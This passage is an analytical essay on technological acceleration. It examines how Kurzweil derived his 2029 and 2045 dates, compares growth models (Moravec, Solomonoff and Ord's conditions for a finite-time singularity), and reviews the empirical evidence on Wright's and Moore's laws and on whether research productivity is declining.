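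Kurzweil uses the calculation to convert other people's forecasts into calendar years. At a debate on molecular manufacturing, a Nobel laureate said that nobody would see self-replicating machines at that scale for a hundred years. Kurzweil replied that a hundred years was about right at the current rate of progress, so it would take only 25 calendar years. If the rate rose continuously, it would take 30. The conversion also assumes that the laureate had not allowed for faster progress and that progress in molecular manufacturing speeds up in step with progress in general, but it is unclear whether either assumption is true.

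### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

Kurzweil estimated how much computing a human brain does, then used his price curve to forecast when $1,000 would buy that much. In his 2001 essay, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second for each connection. This gave 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and a date of about 2023. In his 2005 book, he used 10¹⁶, which gave a date of about 2020, and mentioned that some estimates were a hundred times lower. The essay's dates also assume that the simple calculations a neural connection performs cost at most a hundredth as much as ordinary ones.

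He allowed several more years for software. He thought researchers would learn the brain's methods by scanning it, because the resolution of scanners was doubling every year. In 2005 they had models of about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and he expected good models of all of them by the mid-2020s. He predicted that computers would then pass the Turing test by 2029, a date he had first given in 1999. In this test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, and try to tell which is which.

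Software is the weak part of this derivation. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* notes that Kurzweil argued software would develop fast but did not compare its pace with hardware's or measure it in years. Sharper brain scans also don't amount to an understanding of the brain. In 2024 Kurzweil tied software to hardware more directly. He credits recent AI to neural networks with many layers, which Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of such networks, had described to him in 1964. The approach became practical only when computing was cheap enough. Progress in software therefore depends partly on the falling price of computing, though cheap computing would have achieved little without the right methods and enough data.

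Kurzweil arrived at the date 2045 by comparing the computing power that industry produces in a year with that of all human brains combined, about 10²⁶ calculations per second. In AI Impacts' reconstruction of the argument, the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, and $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. Each year's new machines then match all human brains combined, because a trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000. By the mid-2040s $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second, so a year's production is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. Kurzweil sets the singularity at that point.

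Nothing in Kurzweil's argument requires the figure to be a billion. AI Impacts asks why it would not be disruptive enough to add machines equal to the whole human race every year from the early 2030s, and suggests that the billionfold figure makes more sense as an upper bound. It also notes that the comparison is between a stock (existing human brains) and a flow (the machines produced each year), though this makes little difference if computers last only a few years.

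Kurzweil partly answers doubts about such numbers by pointing out that, on an exponential curve, even a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the dates by only a few years. If computing power doubles every year, a hundredfold error moves them by less than seven years.

The dates are far more sensitive to the growth rate. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in fifteen years takes about 30 doublings, or one every six months. The derivation therefore works only if the doubling time keeps shrinking, to well below a year. With a doubling every sixteen months, the figure Kurzweil gives in 2024, the 30 doublings would take 40 years and end in the early 2070s. In 2005 he also gave a more generous starting point, with $1,000 buying a thousand brains' worth of computing by 2030. From there, the same pace would reach the target in about 2061. Spending ten times as much would bring the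 date forward by only four or five years.

Kurzweil nevertheless keeps the 2045 date in his 2024 book, though he describes a somewhat different event, in which people connect their brains to computers in the cloud and expand their minds "many millions-fold". That is up to a thousand times less than his old standard, which amounted to a billion times the present intelligence for each living person. Ten fewer doublings would bring the date forward by about thirteen years at the new pace, but starting from 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s, it would still fall after 2045.

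### The knee of the curve

In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", after which an exponential trend turns explosive. He illustrated this with a line that runs almost flat and then shoots upwards, but the point where such a line appears to bend depends on where the chart ends.

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years. On a linear chart of those ten years, it seems to take off in about year 7, when it passes a tenth of its final height. On a chart of twenty years, the first decade looks flat because the quantity is still no more than a thousandth of its final height, and the curve seems to take off in about year 17. This bend, or knee, always appears a little over three doublings before the end of the chart, and it disappears on a logarithmic scale. It is therefore unsurprising that in 2024 Kurzweil placed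 the start of the "sharply steepening part" of the curve in the early 2020s, almost two decades after he first saw the knee approaching.

A better argument for the knee starts from Kurzweil's definition of it as the stage at which a trend becomes noticeable, which depends on more than the shape of the curve. In the 1980s the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 computers in two years, and the public paid no attention. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million, also in two years, and the change was hard to miss. The growth rate was the same, but the second increase was large compared with the number of people who might use a computer.

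Kurzweil's parable of the lily pads works for the same reason. The pads double every few days, cover less than 1 percent of a lake when its owner goes on holiday, and fill it after seven more doublings. There is a real last moment when the owner can still save the lake, but it depends on the lake's size. The pads also have to stop spreading once the lake is full, so the parable is an odd fit for a process that is supposed to continue.

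### A rupture for whom?

Kurzweil has maintained that growth rates stay finite. In *Epilogue* (2005), the last chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated that the universe can support about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. In 2024 he called the singularity a metaphor and wrote that "exponential growth does not imply infinity".

Kurzweil asks readers to imagine a thousand scientists who think a thousand times faster than today's, so a year feels like a millennium to them. He uses the example to show how finite growth could still feel like a rupture. The scientists use their time to make themselves faster still, and once they think a million times faster, an hour gives them about a century of thought. Anyone still thinking at the old speed cannot follow what they are doing. The example equates thinking time with progress, so it is open to Max More's objection that fast minds still have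 to wait for slow experiments.

Kurzweil also disagrees with Vinge about whether humans would be left behind. Vinge expected nonhuman minds to take control of events, whereas Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines and improve their own minds quickly enough to adapt.

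## When does accelerating growth reach infinity in finite time?

Accelerating growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if its doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total. Kurzweil's double exponential doesn't meet that condition, even though it speeds up forever. Whether a model of technology contains a literal singularity therefore depends on how strongly progress feeds back on itself, and a small change to the equation can create or remove one.

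### The growth equation

Most models of this feedback start from the equation A′ = kAʳ, where A is the size of whatever is growing, A′ is its yearly increase, k is a constant, and r is the strength of the feedback. If A doubles, the yearly increase is multiplied by 2ʳ. With r = 1 the increase also doubles, so the percentage growth rate stays the same. With r = 2 the increase quadruples, so the percentage rate doubles.

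When r = 1, the natural logarithm of A rises by k every year. If A starts at A₀, its size after t years is A₀eᵏᵗ, which is finite at every date.

When r = 2, the reciprocal 1/A falls by k every year. It starts at 1/A₀, so it reaches zero after 1/(kA₀) years, at which point A is infinite. The hyperbolic example with k = 0.02 and a starting size of 1 therefore has its singularity in year 50.

The same method works for any r above 1. If A starts at 1, the singularity comes after 1/(k(r − 1)) years. In the table, k is always 0.02.

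| r | Size in year 40 | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.96 | never |
| 1 | 2.23 | never |
| 1.01 | 2.23 | year 5000 |
| 1.1 | 2.30 | year 500 |
| 1.5 | 2.78 | year 100 |
| 2 | 5 | year 50 |

Growth reaches infinity in finite time for any exponent r above 1. Moravec, the roboticist whose estimates Vinge had used, was surprised that raising the exponent from 1 to 2 produced a singularity. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that the singularity comes later as r approaches 1. Growth with r = 1.01 is practically exponential for many centuries.

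The value of r usually combines several effects. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, explains where r comes from in recent economic models of AI research. In these models, A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing. A′ is proportional to Lᵏ¹ × A^(1 − k₂), where L is the amount of research labour. The exponent k₁ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The positive number k₂ measures how much harder new ideas become to find.

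With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − k₂, so growth is slower than exponential. But if AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the systems' efficiency also doubles the labour supply. Then r = 1 + k₁ − k₂, which is above 1 whenever k₁ is larger than k₂. For example, if k₁ = 0.7 and k₂ = 0.5, r is 1.2. The singularity in the economist Michael Kremer's model of population growth arises in much the same way, because people produce ideas that support more people.

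Ord points out that such a model describes a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion. The AI systems become cheaper to run, so there can be more of them or they can run faster, but they don't become more intelligent. He thinks the model may still serve as a lower bound, since real systems could also work on increasing their intelligence.

### A test for any growth law

Nothing requires feedback to follow a power of A, so Ord replaces the equation with A′ = f(A), where f can be any rule that gives the speed of growth at each size. Where A is growing at speed f(A), a small further gain dA takes dA/f(A) of time. Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

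t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

A reaches infinity at t* if the integral is finite, and never does if it is infinite. Growth must also stay positive, because A cannot grow past a level where f falls to zero. Mathematicians call this test Osgood's criterion, and *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) applies it to AI.

The rule f(A) = A log A shows why the test is needed. Its percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit as A grows, so growth is faster than any exponential. Yet the integral is infinite. The doubling times make this easier to see. Under f(A) = A², starting from 2, successive doublings take 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on of a unit of time, which add up to half a unit. Under f(A) = A log A, the nth doubling takes about 1/n of a unit. These times also shrink to zero, but so slowly that their sum grows without limit.

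The solution is A = A₀^(eᵗ), a double exponential. Starting from 2, A is about 6.6 at time 1, 168 at time 2 and 1.1 million at time 3. At time 5 it has 45 digits but is still finite.

Small changes to f(A) = A log A can determine whether growth reaches a singularity. Squaring the logarithm, to make f(A) = A(log A)², produces one. Multiplying A log A by the logarithm of log A does not, and A then grows as a triple exponential. Ord considers the range of continuous equations of this kind that give faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity narrow, but not absurdly so. If each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another, the total would have the form A log A. Duplicated effort or scarcer ideas could easily push growth back below that level.

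### How knowledge turns into speed

Moravec and Kurzweil modeled similar feedback loops, in which knowledge makes computers faster and fast computers add to knowledge. They got different results because they made different assumptions about how much knowledge speeds up computers.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers. He supposed that the effects of innovations multiply. For example, a better sorting method might halve the work a task needs, and a better circuit might double the number of components that fit in a given space. Each addition to W therefore multiplies V, which gives V = eᵂ. When people do all the research at a steady pace, W grows linearly and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law.

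Moravec then assumed that computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, so that W′ = V. Because V is the exponential of W, its percentage growth rate equals W′, which is now V. Speed therefore follows V′ = V², the case r = 2, and reaches infinity at a finite date.

In the version he considered most realistic, people keep contributing at a steady rate and computers gradually overtake them, so W′ = 1 + V. For a long time, growth looks like an ordinary Moore's law. Computers contribute as much as people only when V reaches 1, and the singularity comes one doubling time later, measured at the old rate. If computer speed had been doubling every two years, the singularity would come two years after computers matched people's contribution.

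Moravec soon called the assumption V = eᵂ, in which computing speed V grows exponentially with knowledge W, "surely too optimistic". He reasoned that new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and that searching a larger body of knowledge may take more computing. But growth still reached infinity in finite time when he weakened the assumption. He first made speed the exponential of the square root of knowledge, and then made it proportional to W², on the grounds that knowledge might increase both the power of each computer and the number of computers. Growth was merely exponential only when he made speed proportional to knowledge.

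In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil first assumed that computing power (V) is proportional to knowledge (W), and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Both then grow exponentially. He next multiplied the growth rate of knowledge by the resources devoted to computing, which he assumed also grow exponentially. The percentage growth rate of knowledge then rises exponentially, so knowledge grows as a double exponential.

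Sandberg asks why these resources should grow independently of knowledge. The question is a good one, because under Kurzweil's law cheaper computing attracts more spending, and the appendix attributes economic growth to technology. If resources rise in proportion to knowledge, W′ becomes proportional to W² and the singularity returns. Sandberg thinks any positive feedback from knowledge to resources would have this effect. That is slightly too strong, because resources that rose only with the logarithm of knowledge would give another double exponential.

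Leaving out the constants, the models compare as follows.

| Model | Speed | Growth of knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, computers do the research | V = eᵂ | W′ = V | singularity |
| Moravec, weaker version | V = W² | W′ = V + 1 | singularity |
| Kurzweil, no added resources | V = W | W′ = V | exponential |
| Kurzweil, resources growing exponentially | V = W | W′ = V × eᵗ | double exponential |
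| Kurzweil's model with resources proportional to knowledge | V = W | W′ = V × W | singularity |

Kurzweil defended his choice in a 2003 exchange with Moravec and Vinge, part of which Sandberg quotes. He found it hard to justify making knowledge grow in proportion to a power of itself greater than 1, but thought he could justify a logarithm. He used the internet as an example. If the number of users doubles, twice as many people benefit, but the value to each rises only with the logarithm of the number. A network of n users is therefore worth about n log n, and a similar effect in knowledge, W, would make it grow at a rate proportional to W log W. Robert Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet networking standard, had valued such a network at n², which Kurzweil considered an overstatement. If Metcalfe's formula applied to knowledge, growth would reach infinity in finite time.

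The network argument is only an analogy, because a network's value to its users need not determine how fast knowledge produces more knowledge. Kurzweil also weakened his own case in the appendix by calling the assumption that speed is proportional to knowledge conservative, because the effects of innovations usually multiply. Some of his examples of this are close to Moravec's. Taken literally, multiplying effects make speed grow exponentially with knowledge (V = eᵂ), which leads to a singularity.

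His other reasons were that the data already fitted a double exponential and that a finite world can hardly contain infinite knowledge. Finite resources mean that the hyperbolic equation must fail before it reaches infinity, but not that it fails early or that a double exponential would better describe the years before it fails.

Moravec and Kurzweil disagree partly because knowledge has no unit, so each can define W, the amount of knowledge, to suit his equation. Computer speed can be measured. In Moravec's model with computers doing the research, each doubling of speed halves the time to the next doubling, whereas in Kurzweil's simplest model that time stays the same. The long record of computing does not show which model is right, because people did nearly all the research during that period.

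### Solomonoff's infinity point

An older model accounts for the money spent on artificial researchers. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the theory of machine learning, asked what would happen once machines could do the work of computer scientists. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years when the research community stays at its existing human size. If AI doubles the community's effective size, the halving time falls to two years. As computing gets cheaper, the same budget adds more artificial researchers each year.

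His equations combine into one for the size of the community, c, whose growth rate, c′, contains a c² term. The community therefore becomes infinite in finite time for any positive level of spending. If a year's budget, at the starting price, buys machines equal to the whole human community, this takes about 4½ years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21½. Cutting spending a hundredfold delays the singularity by only about 17 years, because in this model falling prices eventually make up for almost any budget cut.

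Solomonoff, too, took the infinity as a sign that his equations break down as that date approaches. He thought the critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. Past declines had required a series of radically new technologies. He could see several more coming, but his confidence in any beyond those was based only on past performance. He still thought a hundredfold increase in the effective community was very likely within the 11 years.

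Ord presents a simpler version of the idea, using the same numbers as Yudkowsky's scenario. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, which means infinitely many are complete after 4 years.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and they finish after 46.5 months, or 3.875 years. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but now takes a month, as does every doubling after it.

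Speed is 64 times its starting level at the end of year 4, when it would otherwise have become infinite. It then doubles 12 times a year, growing by a factor of 4,096 annually. This is exponential growth with a fixed doubling time, so it has no singularity. A shorter minimum doubling time would only raise the final growth rate, to 365 doublings a year if the minimum were one day.

### Why generation time decides the matter

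Ord turns this observation into a general result about the generation time, which is how long one round of the feedback loop takes. In a differential equation, each improvement takes effect immediately, but in practice somebody has to design, build and train the next system before it can contribute. Ord compares this with the feedback howl between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are too short to hear, but the steps in AI development may last months or years.

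If every round of growth takes the same time, a system can't reach infinity in finite time, however much it gains per round, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. For example, a system of size A that starts at 2 and gains A² in each round grows to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million in four rounds. This growth is double-exponential, but the continuous equation A′ = A², also starting at 2, reaches infinity after half a unit of time.

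A singularity therefore requires the rounds themselves to get shorter. Ord's theorem says that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
- The gains add up to infinity, so that A rises past every finite level.

Ord calls these the Zeno condition and the boundlessness condition. If the Zeno condition fails, A is finite at every date, because only finitely many finite gains have occurred by then. Without boundlessness, A stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. If both conditions hold, A passes every finite level before the date when the infinite sequence of rounds ends.

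A becomes infinite in finite time only if the rounds take a finite total time and their gains add up to infinity. Doing very well on one condition cannot make up for failing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2ᴬ, there is no singularity, because the times 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have no finite total. But if the nth round takes 1/n¹·⁰¹ of a year and adds only 1/n to A, the times add up to about 101 years and the gains add up to infinity, so A becomes infinite in about year 101. The curve becomes vertical because the rounds get shorter, and the gains do not need to grow.

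Doubling time can shrink towards zero without producing a singularity. If each round takes a month, but the first doubles A, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by eight, and so on, the doubling time keeps shrinking. No singularity follows, because the generation time is still a month. The one-month floor in Solomonoff's example stops the acceleration only because each round there produces exactly one doubling.

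The mathematics is simple and seems beyond dispute if improvements arrive in separate rounds. Ord gets the same result from continuous equations with a built-in delay, so it does not depend on separate rounds. It is still unclear how short the loops in AI development could become. An AI system can already rewrite the software that directs its own work in seconds, but training a new model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines might take decades. Ord expects gains from the shortest loops to run out quickly if the slower parts of the process stay the same, and he thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero.

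On this view, growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity is the normal case. Ord sketches how it might look if each round improves A by a constant factor. Progress begins as an exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then eventually flattens as A approaches some limit.

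The theorem still allows a loop with a fixed generation time of one week to produce double-exponential growth. Such growth would not reach infinity in finite time, but that difference might not matter to people living through it.

### What the data can and cannot show

A rising growth rate does not by itself show that a singularity is coming. Ord describes a measure of AI ability that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. Someone who knows only the equation A′ = kAʳ would conclude that r is above 1 and that A will reach infinity in finite time. But if the monthly rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. After a year A is more than a thousand times its starting size, but it remains finite at every later date.

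Jafari and colleagues are more optimistic about such tests. They propose to estimate an elasticity, r in the growth equation, which is the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when capability rises by 1 percent. They prove that if improvement is always at least as fast as a power law with an exponent above 1, capability becomes infinite by a date they can calculate. The proof requires the condition to hold at every level of capability, but data can cover only the levels systems have already reached.

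Two of the models above show how a test on past data could mislead. Growth of the form A log A has an elasticity of 1.14 when A is 1,000 and 1.07 when A is a million. The elasticity is always above 1, but this model has no singularity. In Moravec's model of people and computers working together, which does have a singularity, the elasticity of computer speed is only about 1.01 while computers contribute a hundredth as much as people, and rises to 1.5 when they contribute equally. Early measurements would therefore wrongly suggest a singularity in the first model rather than the second.

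Ord concludes that an elasticity above 1 is some evidence for a coming explosion and one below 1 is some evidence against it. Neither can settle the question without strong assumptions about the form of f. Measurements of AI ability are also noisy, and near the boundary tiny differences can change the outcome. He would also look at how the elasticity is changing and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

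The choice of measure can matter as much as the data. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so they have improved exponentially on a scale based on the odds of winning. The elasticity is 0 on the Elo scale and 1 on the odds scale. Jafari and colleagues fix a standard scale and claim that their elasticity would stay the same under any rescaling of the underlying test losses that keeps the losses in order, but the chess example counts against that claim.

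Taking logarithms cannot create or remove a singularity, because a quantity becomes infinite exactly when its logarithm does. To that extent, whether growth reaches a singularity depends less on the scale than whether it is faster than exponential. But the choice of measure does matter when one measure has a ceiling and another does not. Suppose a system makes one error in every hundred tasks, then one in a thousand, and finally none. The average number of tasks between errors goes from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, while the success rate rises from 99 percent to 100 percent.

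Ord says the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, behaves somewhat like this. The time horizon is the length of the longest task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. Similarly, the first mathematical description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from the choice of coordinates.

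Most of the dangers that worry Ord also do not require a literal singularity. Suppose that AI makes research ten times faster, so that each year brings what would have been a decade of progress. Exponential growth would remain exponential, but a company six months behind its rival would trail by what used to be five years of progress, and the authorities would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance. Ord fears that AI capabilities would then outrun both safety research and the public's ability to understand what was happening.

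## Does learning make progress exponential?

Learning alone usually brings smaller and smaller percentage gains. Many technologies have still improved exponentially for decades, because producers made exponentially more of them and firms and governments paid for exponentially more research. These rising inputs partly explain the hardware curve that Vinge and Kurzweil extrapolated.

### Wright's law

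In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the costs of making airplanes, proposed that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Cumulative production is the total number of units ever made, so it keeps rising even when yearly output is flat. Suppose the cost falls by 20% with each doubling, and a factory that has made 1,000 units can make the next one for $100. After 2,000 units the cost is $80, after 4,000 it is $64, and after 8,000 it is about $51.

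Cost is proportional to y⁻ʷ, where y is cumulative production and w sets how fast costs fall. If cost falls 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, w is about 0.32. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) reports that the cost of Ford's Model T followed the law quite well for a time. The usual explanation is that people learn by doing, so the number of units made roughly measures how much they have learned.

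Each doubling of cumulative output requires as many new units as the producer has made in its whole history, so each equal percentage cut in unit cost takes more production than the last. If unit cost falls 20 percent with each doubling, halving it takes about 8.6 times the cumulative output, and cutting it a thousandfold takes about two billion times the cumulative output.

The pace of progress therefore depends on how quickly production grows. Suppose the factory makes 250 units a year and never expands. Its cumulative output takes 4 years to double the first time, then 8, then 16, then 32. If the factory instead expands so that cumulative output doubles every 4 years, the cost falls by 20 percent every 4 years, which is exponential improvement.

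| Year | Cost with constant production | Cost with cumulative output doubling every 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 4 | $80 | $80 |
| 12 | $64 | $51 |
| 28 | $51 | $21 |
| 60 | $41 | $3.50 |

The workers learn equally well in both columns. Only the growth of production differs.

Devendra Sahal showed in 1979 that if cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, and cost follows Wright's law with exponent w, then cost falls exponentially at the rate m = wg. But cost could also fall exponentially for an unrelated reason, such as research in another industry, while production happens to grow exponentially. Plotting cost against cumulative production would then show a perfect Wright's law with w = m/g, even if nobody learned anything from making the product. Cheaper goods also sell better, so falling costs may cause some of the growth in production. A good fit to Wright's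 law is therefore weak evidence of learning by doing.

### Testing the laws on past data

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared Wright's law with Moore's law and four other formulas. The paper extends "Moore's law" beyond chips to the claim that the cost of any technology falls by a constant percentage each year, however much of it people make. The data covered 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer, with 10 to 39 years of production figures and inflation-adjusted unit costs for each.

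They tested the formulas by backtesting. For each technology, they picked a past year, fitted a formula to the data from before that year, and used it to forecast later costs that were already known. They repeated this from other starting years and measured how the errors grew as the forecasts reached further ahead.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was almost as accurate. The difference appeared mainly in long-range forecasts, where it was borderline statistically significant. A formula from Nordhaus that combines the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. In another model, falling costs come entirely from economies of scale, so cost depends on the current year's output and not on the total ever made. That model did worse at short range but not much worse overall, which suggests that some of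 the savings people attribute to learning come from producing at a larger scale.

Wright's law had a small advantage in the backtests, but there the production figures for later years were already known. Wright's law forecasts the cost at a given level of production, whereas Moore's law forecasts it for a given date. To forecast the cost in a future year with Wright's law, a real forecaster would have to guess the production figures, which would add to the error.

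The two laws performed alike for the reason Sahal had identified. Cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every series, and the value of w that Nagy and colleagues measured for each technology was close to m/g. Their database had too few technologies with stalled or suddenly surging production to separate the laws. If production of solar panels began to grow faster, for example, Wright's law implies that their cost would also fall faster, but Moore's law implies that it would keep falling at the same rate.

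These results support part of Kurzweil's case. Exponential improvement is common well outside computing, and information technologies differ from the others mainly in how fast they improve. But the sample probably favours successful products, since a technology needed at least ten unbroken years of production data to qualify. Not everything gets cheaper, either, and Nagy and colleagues did not expect the cost of coal-fired electricity, then about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, to fall any further.

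Later researchers have mostly refined the treatment of errors. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modeled the costs of 53 technologies as random walks with downward drift, in which cost falls by an average percentage each year, plus or minus a random shock with a lasting effect. They derived a formula for how forecast errors should grow over time, and it worked well on past data for many technologies at once. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) again found that Wright's law only slightly outperforms Moore's. When one law missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

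The errors can be large and occur in both directions. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of such methods, describes a 2021 comparison in which both expert judgement and formulas based on the two laws tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall in six energy technologies. The same review reports a success for chips, though over only four years. Researchers fitted Moore's law to transistor counts up to 2014, and the counts through 2018 all fell within the forecast range.

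The laws may not carry over from single products to whole economies. *Technological knowledge progress* applied them to data from 66 developing and emerging economies between 1995 and 2017. Moore's law still showed progress over time, but the formulas agreed less closely than they had for individual products. Kurzweil's law is about technology in general, so growth curves for individual products are not enough to support it.

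### How much research the gains required

Production is only one of the inputs to progress. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) asked how much research it took to sustain growth. They treated the growth rate as the effective number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the rate of improvement per unit of research effort. If a technology improves by a steady percentage a year while the effective number of researchers doubles, research productivity has halved.

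Moore's law, in its original sense, is their best-known case. Keeping chip density doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s, so research effort grew by nearly 7 percent a year while the rate of improvement stayed the same. A chart of chip density alone would show the steady improvement but not the growing effort behind it.

Nobody keeps a count of the people working on Moore's law, so Bloom and colleagues estimated it from research spending. As they explain in their *Online Appendix* (2019), they collected the research budgets of more than 35 companies and used each company's share of semiconductor patents to estimate how much of its budget went to chips. In one version, they counted the whole budget of a specialist such as Intel but only part of the budget of a conglomerate such as IBM. They then divided spending by the pay of highly educated workers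 to get an effective number of researchers.

Graduate pay is an imperfect way to convert spending into research effort, because the average talent of graduates may have fallen as more people went to college. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeated the calculations in two ways, first adding a percentage point to the annual growth of graduate pay, then using national output per person instead of pay. The estimated rise in effort for chips falls from 18-fold to about 11- or 12-fold. The table gives the range from these two checks.

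| What improved | Period | Change in research productivity per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −5.6 to −5.8% |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −5.0 to −8.9% |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −3.2 to −6.3% |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −2.1 to −5.1% |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −2.4 to +2.4% |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −2.4 to −2.5% |
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1 to −4.4% |

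The ranges for crops are wide mostly because the estimates depend on which research is counted. Breeding better seed is clearly relevant, but protecting crops from pests also affects yields, and including that work changes the estimates enough to reverse the sign for cotton.

In medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted the new drugs approved by the American regulator. Research effort rose ninefold from 1970, while approvals showed little trend for most of the period. Approvals per effective researcher had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered, for an overall fall by a factor of 5. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a simple count treats minor and major drugs alike, and they preferred to study particular diseases, comparing falls in death rates with the number of scientific publications on each disease.

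Bloom and colleagues measured ideas across the whole American economy by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain. Their main estimate was that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

Critics mostly accept that research effort has risen but dispute what the rise means. A chapter from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, treats the choice of measure as central to the dispute. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* had objected similarly to an early version of the paper, questioning why constant percentage gains should be the benchmark.

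The choice of benchmark matters a great deal in some cases and very little in others. Suppose a fixed team of breeders adds the same number of bushels per acre every year. Once yields have doubled, each year's gain is half as large in percentage terms, so measured research productivity falls by half even though the team is doing as well as ever. American crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, so measuring gains in percentages explains only about a twofold fall. Corn research productivity fell by a factor of between 7 and 35 in forty years, so ideas for raising corn yields got harder to find on either benchmark.

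For chips, the answer is the opposite. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies density by about three million. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, so each researcher in 2014 added more than 150,000 times as many transistors to a chip per year as one did in 1971. Someone counting transistors could reasonably say that ideas have become far easier to find. But percentage growth is still the right benchmark for judging Kurzweil's law, because a law of exponential progress is a claim about percentages.

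Alston and Pardey (2022) object in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* that Bloom and colleagues usually compare this year's growth with this year's researchers, even though research adds to a stock of knowledge that contributes to growth over many years and can also lose value. This is a weakness, but a constant delay would not produce the measured decline in research productivity. If effort grows by 7 percent a year and results take ten years to arrive, using current effort instead of effort from ten years earlier roughly halves measured productivity in every year and leaves its rate of decline unchanged. Bloom and colleagues did allow for a five-year delay in one measure of chip progress.

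It makes more difference if knowledge becomes obsolete. When pests adapt to a resistant variety of wheat, breeders have to replace it just to maintain yields. Researchers may then be finding useful ideas as often as before but using more of them to offset such losses. Growth would still require more research, though not because ideas had become harder to find.

Another reply, based on Kurzweil's account of paradigms, is that research productivity should fall as a method nears the top of its S-curve and recover when people switch to a new one. This could explain a decline in a single field, and drug approvals, which have partly recovered, may be an example. It fits the result for the whole economy less well, because national productivity includes the gains from every switch people made between 1930 and 2015.

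### Jones's equation

In 1995 Charles Jones, one of the paper's authors, had proposed the equation that the AI models in the previous section borrow:

A′ = δL^λ × A^(1 − β).

Here A is the level of technology as a whole, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. λ (lambda) and β (beta) correspond to k₁ and k₂ in those models.

The parameter λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, which Ord calls "stepping on toes". With λ = 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the yearly gain. Ord uses "fishing out" for the growing scarcity of ideas, which β measures.

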